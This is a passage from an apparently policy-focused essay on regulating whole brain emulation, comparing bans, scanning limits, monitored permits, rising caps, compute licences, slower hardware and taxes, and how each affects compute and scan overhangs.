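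The two objections can conflict. If emulations were trustworthy safety researchers, a sudden supply of thousands might be welcome, and the overhang would make up for some of the lost time. Anyone who fears the sudden release has to think many of the emulations would be dangerous, or that people would use them dangerously.

The memo's author doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI. Small errors in a brain model could alter a person's character, and developers can inspect and test AI systems more easily. Brain research might also help AI developers before it produced an emulation. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of emulation with that of neuromorphic AI, which borrows general principles from the brain without copying any particular one. A partial understanding of how the brain learns might be enough to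 build such a system. A restriction only on running emulations would not stop brain research, so it could delay any help emulations might give with AI safety while the research continued to speed up AI.

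## Restrictions designed to avoid a build-up

A legislature that wanted to restrict emulation runs without building up an overhang could restrict scanning or computing power as well, allow a few runs during a ban, or limit how many emulations people may start after it. How well these measures work depends partly on how the ban ends.

### How a ban can end

A ban with a fixed end date gives operators the best chance to prepare. They can rent chips and buy scans in advance, then start all their emulations the day it ends. In the earlier example, with capacity doubling every two years, 640 emulations would start the day a ten-year ban ended. A known date would probably enlarge the scan overhang too, because investors will pay for an expensive human scan more readily if they know when they can legally use it.

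Bradley and Saad raise the possibility of a global moratorium on deep-learning and emulation systems more advanced than current ones, at least until there is an adequate plan for keeping such systems safe and treating them ethically. They concede that this may be unrealistic. Because the moratorium would have no fixed end date, investors would have less reason to stockpile scans. But if it ended when a single condition was met, all the accumulated scans and computing power could still come into use at once, perhaps after a longer delay than any legislature would have chosen. Separate conditions for emulating mice, emulating the first few humans and commercial use would make the change more gradual. Somebody would have to judge whether developers had met each condition, and companies that already owned scans would press for quick approval.

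A ban can also end early, for instance if a court strikes it down or a new government repeals it. If this takes operators by surprise, most suitable chips will be busy with other work, so the number of emulations may grow more slowly in the first weeks than it would after a scheduled end. The danger is that no rules will replace the ban, and only money will limit the number of emulations once operators have found the chips.

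Or one country may ignore the ban, which releases only the part of the overhang it controls. Five years into the example, the whole world could start 113 emulations. A country with a tenth of the chips could start about 11, and the United States, with 72% of the chips, about 81. A small early release is less abrupt than a large late one, but other countries might then drop their own bans to avoid falling behind. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that states will probably accept prolonged restraint on AI only if they are confident their rivals are complying, and warns that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand or keep inspectors out of military data centres.

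### Limits on scanning

A legislature could forbid scanning whole human brains as well as running emulations of them. Medical researchers would still want to scan small samples, so the law would have to limit how much of one brain anyone could image. That would stop human scans from accumulating, but not preserved brains. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival. Most said that emulation could mostly or fully count as reviving the person, so they would still have a reason to store brains.

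The wait for the first scan after the ban would enlarge the compute overhang. If the wait lasted five years, 3,620 emulations could start instead of 640. They would all be copies of the first person or first few people scanned. Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative argument for scanning brains early therefore counts against this kind of limit.

Inspectors could probably find a project that used thousands of microscopes, but a cheap method would be harder to police. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome, who thought a scan of every synapse in a human brain was feasible within a year for less than $100 million. That looks very optimistic. On Collins and colleagues' figures, even the fastest hypothetical method would need 11,400 microscopes to finish in a year, at a cost of $3.4 billion.

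A scan made before the ban would be a more lasting problem. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to another state that a developer has deleted every copy of an AI model. The owner of a scan would have the same difficulty proving that every copy of it was gone.

### A few monitored runs

Instead of forbidding all runs, a regulator could issue a small number of permits, first for worms, fish and flies, then for mice and monkeys, and eventually for a handful of humans. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals to find out which biological details matter, which would make work on larger brains less risky. McIntyre also advised experimenting on simpler brains first. They were giving scientific advice, not proposing a law, but a permit system could follow the same order:

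1. A laboratory shows that its emulation of a smaller animal behaves as the living animal does, and responds in the same way when researchers interfere with its neurons.
2. The regulator lets the laboratory run a fixed number of emulations of the next species, with virtual painkillers ready and an independent monitor watching for distress.
3. After a set period, the regulator uses the monitor's records to decide whether to stop, repeat the stage or move on.

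The first step needs a test that does not yet exist. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation.

Suppose the regulator allows 20 human emulations to run for ten years. Together they live 200 emulation-years, compared with about 1,800 if the population had grown unrestricted. If a fault takes five years to appear, only 20 emulations are running when it does, instead of 113 without a restriction or 3,620 after a sudden release. Permits therefore allow some early suffering so that slow faults can be found in a very small population.

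Restrictions that allow only a small number of monitored emulations do nothing to reduce the compute overhang, and they make it easier to use. After ten years, operators would have a tested brain model and at least one good scan, so only the law would stop them from filling every available chip. The monitored emulations would probably have better lives than commercial ones, so while their records could reveal an error in the brain model, they would not show what happens when an employer wants more work from a thousand copies.

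A laboratory could also run many more emulations than it has permits for if only the ones it keeps are counted. Carboncopies, the foundation that disputed Eon's fly upload, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems. A laboratory might try hundreds of versions to get 20 it wants to keep, so every version it runs should count toward its permits.

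Storing failed versions would be cheap. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) recommends keeping enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later and improve their lives, and suggests that developers might reasonably spend about 0.1% of their budget on this. The disks for one human emulation would cost less than $40,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of running it for a year. But if operators promised to revive every failed version once they could repair it, those versions would add to the number of emulations waiting to start.

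Knowledge of how the brain works is harder to contain than emulations are. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can emulate a whole one, that AI developers will use what they learn, and that a leakproof project is implausible. Staged runs would increase the risk by showing which partial models work. This objection is much weaker if AI developers already have systems more capable than anything they could build from a partial brain model.

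### Raising a cap gradually

A cap would limit how many emulations could run at once. Bostrom and Shulman do not propose a number, but they argue for regulating how digital minds reproduce. If somebody can mass-produce minds that support any cause, they write, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or control the copying. A universal basic income would need similar controls. They also want rules against creating minds that would not have adequately good lives. They doubt that requiring consent would protect digital minds enough, because one unusually compliant individual could be copied into "an enormous exploited underclass". They offer all these proposals very tentatively.

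In the following example, a ten-year ban is followed by a cap of 20 emulations that doubles every year. The last two columns show how many emulations the available chips could run if their capacity had doubled every two years, or every year, since emulation became possible.

| Years after the ban | Cap | Chips could run, doubling every two years | Chips could run, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
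| 0 | 20 | 640 | 20,480 |
| 2 | 80 | 1,280 | 81,920 |
| 4 | 320 | 2,560 | 327,680 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 1.3 million |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10,240 | 5.2 million |
| 10 | 20,480 | 20,480 | 21 million |

If everyone obeys the cap, it restores the gradual growth that the ban prevented. The population takes ten years to reach about 20,000, so a fault that develops slowly has time to appear while few emulations are running. Each scheduled increase is also a deadline for the legislature to extend legal protections, and a chance to stop if something has gone wrong.

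Whether the cap, which doubles every year, uses up the overhang depends on how fast hardware improves. If hardware doubles every two years, the cap catches up with it after ten years and can then lapse without a jump in the number of emulations. If hardware also doubles every year, the chips can always run 1,024 times as many emulations as the law allows, and abolishing the cap in year ten would allow 21 million more emulations at once. To catch up by then, the cap would have to quadruple every year. A legislature therefore has to choose between raising the cap slowly and ending it early, and it needs to track hardware progress to set a sensible schedule.

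An operator permitted 20 emulations could run them at five times human speed and get 100 subjective years from them every calendar year. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the amount of experience depends on the computation performed, not on how much clock time it takes. A limit on subjective years would therefore be a better safeguard than a limit on copies, though inspectors would find it harder to check.

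Enforcement is hardest at the beginning, when the cap is lowest and spare capacity is greatest relative to it. With yearly doubling, the 20 legal emulations would occupy less than 0.1% of the chips available for emulation on the first day. Running another 20 secretly would require hiding only the same small share. Scarcity would also make cheating profitable. At 30% more computing per dollar each year, an emulation that costs $350 million a year at the start of the ban would cost about $25 million at the end. If a customer would still pay $100 million, an illegal operator could make $75 million a year from each copy. An emulation might by then need only about 5 megawatts instead of 27, which would be easy to hide in a large data centre.

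Inspectors who found 500 illegal copies would also have to decide whether deleting them would count as killing. In an interview with Live Science, Sandberg described deleting an emulation and restoring it from a backup as a partial death, since it loses only its most recent memories. But *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports that some supporters of emulation believe every copy immediately becomes a distinct person whose termination would be a death. Inspectors could pause the copies, though that would only postpone the decision. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, which would remove one motive for making them.

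### Licences for large computing facilities

A licensing system would let chips accumulate but control where people could run emulations. Barnett describes a similar plan for AI, in which governments move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and check that nobody uses them for forbidden training. Barnett focuses on training because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, whereas the finished model can run on a few. Running a human emulation is easier to police than running an AI model, because it takes 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

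Memory would be a natural basis for the licence. A human emulation needs roughly 0.8 to 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many synapses programmers can delete. A rule for sites with more than half a petabyte of fast memory would cover every such emulation, but also every large AI data centre. Inspectors would therefore have to tell an emulation from an AI system without reading customers' data. Barnett reports early work on checking what chips are doing, but says the methods must advance well beyond prototypes before they could withstand a determined state.

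Such a rule would not protect mice, because a simple mouse emulation needs only about 20 GPUs with 1.6 terabytes of memory in total, which would fit in a few ordinary servers. As software improved, human emulations would gradually fall below the threshold too. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given AI ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, so a fixed threshold soon becomes too high. If a human emulation came to need only 200 chips, the threshold would have to fall from 500 terabytes to less than 16.

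Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern any hardware that could house digital minds, not just large sites. They include private computers because an owner could create, imprison and mistreat a mind there without anyone noticing. They compare the service needed to child protection. They imagine preserving privacy with a digital inspector that looks at everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the visit. Under a ban on running emulations, the inspector could not itself be an emulation, but an AI system might do the job.

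### Slowing hardware or raising the price

Slowing hardware progress would reduce the compute overhang directly. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg mentioned slowing Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper and more powerful chips, as one precaution against a late and sudden breakthrough in AI. He thought such precautions would be very hard to arrange and asked who would want to slow Moore's law.

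The effect could be large. If capacity doubled every four years instead of every two, a ten-year ban would release 113 emulations instead of 640. Governments could also find the factories. Barnett notes that a handful of plants make nearly all advanced AI chips, that few companies supply the chips' high-bandwidth memory, and that new chips are considerably easier to track than ones already sold. But a government would have to slow the whole chip industry for the sake of emulations that did not yet exist. If governments slowed chip production because of AI, the emulation overhang would also shrink, though in the example above a tenfold improvement in emulation software would more than cancel the reduction.

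A tax could slow the release without restricting the chips. Bradley and Saad suggest taxing AI systems according to how strongly they show signs of having moral interests and how badly their owners would be treating them if they had such interests. They intend the tax to discourage mistreatment, but a tax on emulations could also control their number. In the example above, the yearly cost of running an emulation falls from $350 million to $25 million during the ban. A yearly tax of $325 million per emulation would restore the old price, and the legislature could then lower the tax every year. The legislature could not be sure how many emulations people would start at a given price, whereas a cap fixes the number. Bradley and Saad also warn that taxes and other restrictions could drive customers to black markets or to freely available systems that escape the rules.

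### Comparing the designs

| Design | Early suffering | Compute overhang | Scan overhang | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all runs, then no limits | None during the ban, possibly a great deal afterwards | Grows | Can grow | Good for humans while each needs thousands of chips, poor for small animals |
| Ban on human scans and runs | No human suffering until after the first scan | Grows for longer | No new human scans, but preserved brains accumulate | Good while scanning needs thousands of microscopes |
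| A few monitored runs | Some, in a small population | Grows and becomes easier to use | Can grow | Good at known sites, but knowledge leaks |
| Rising cap after a ban | Starts small and grows with the cap | Shrinks only if the cap rises faster than hardware | Operators use it up slowly | Hardest in the first years |
| Licences for large facilities | Depends on the terms of the licence | Grows under supervision | No direct effect | Good for humans at first, poor for mice |
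| Slower hardware | Less, because fewer can start | Grows more slowly | No direct effect | Few factories to watch, very little political support |

Several of these restrictions would work better together. Monitored runs could show where to set a cap at first, and licences would give inspectors a list of places to check. A legislature would do best to write the cap into the same law as the ban. If it waited until the ban was about to end, it would be negotiating with companies that already had scans, chips and customers.

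Most of the designs also depend on other countries. Bostrom and Shulman prefer joint action because developers and countries that care most about digital minds could lose all influence if they restricted themselves so tightly that they fell behind. In 2023 they thought it too early to call for government regulation and recommended research and voluntary measures instead. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey were unsure whether a moratorium would include countries such as China, or what exactly it would forbid. One reason they gave for expecting less political conflict over digital minds' rights was a gradual introduction with careful coordination of policy. A cap could provide this only in countries that adopted it.
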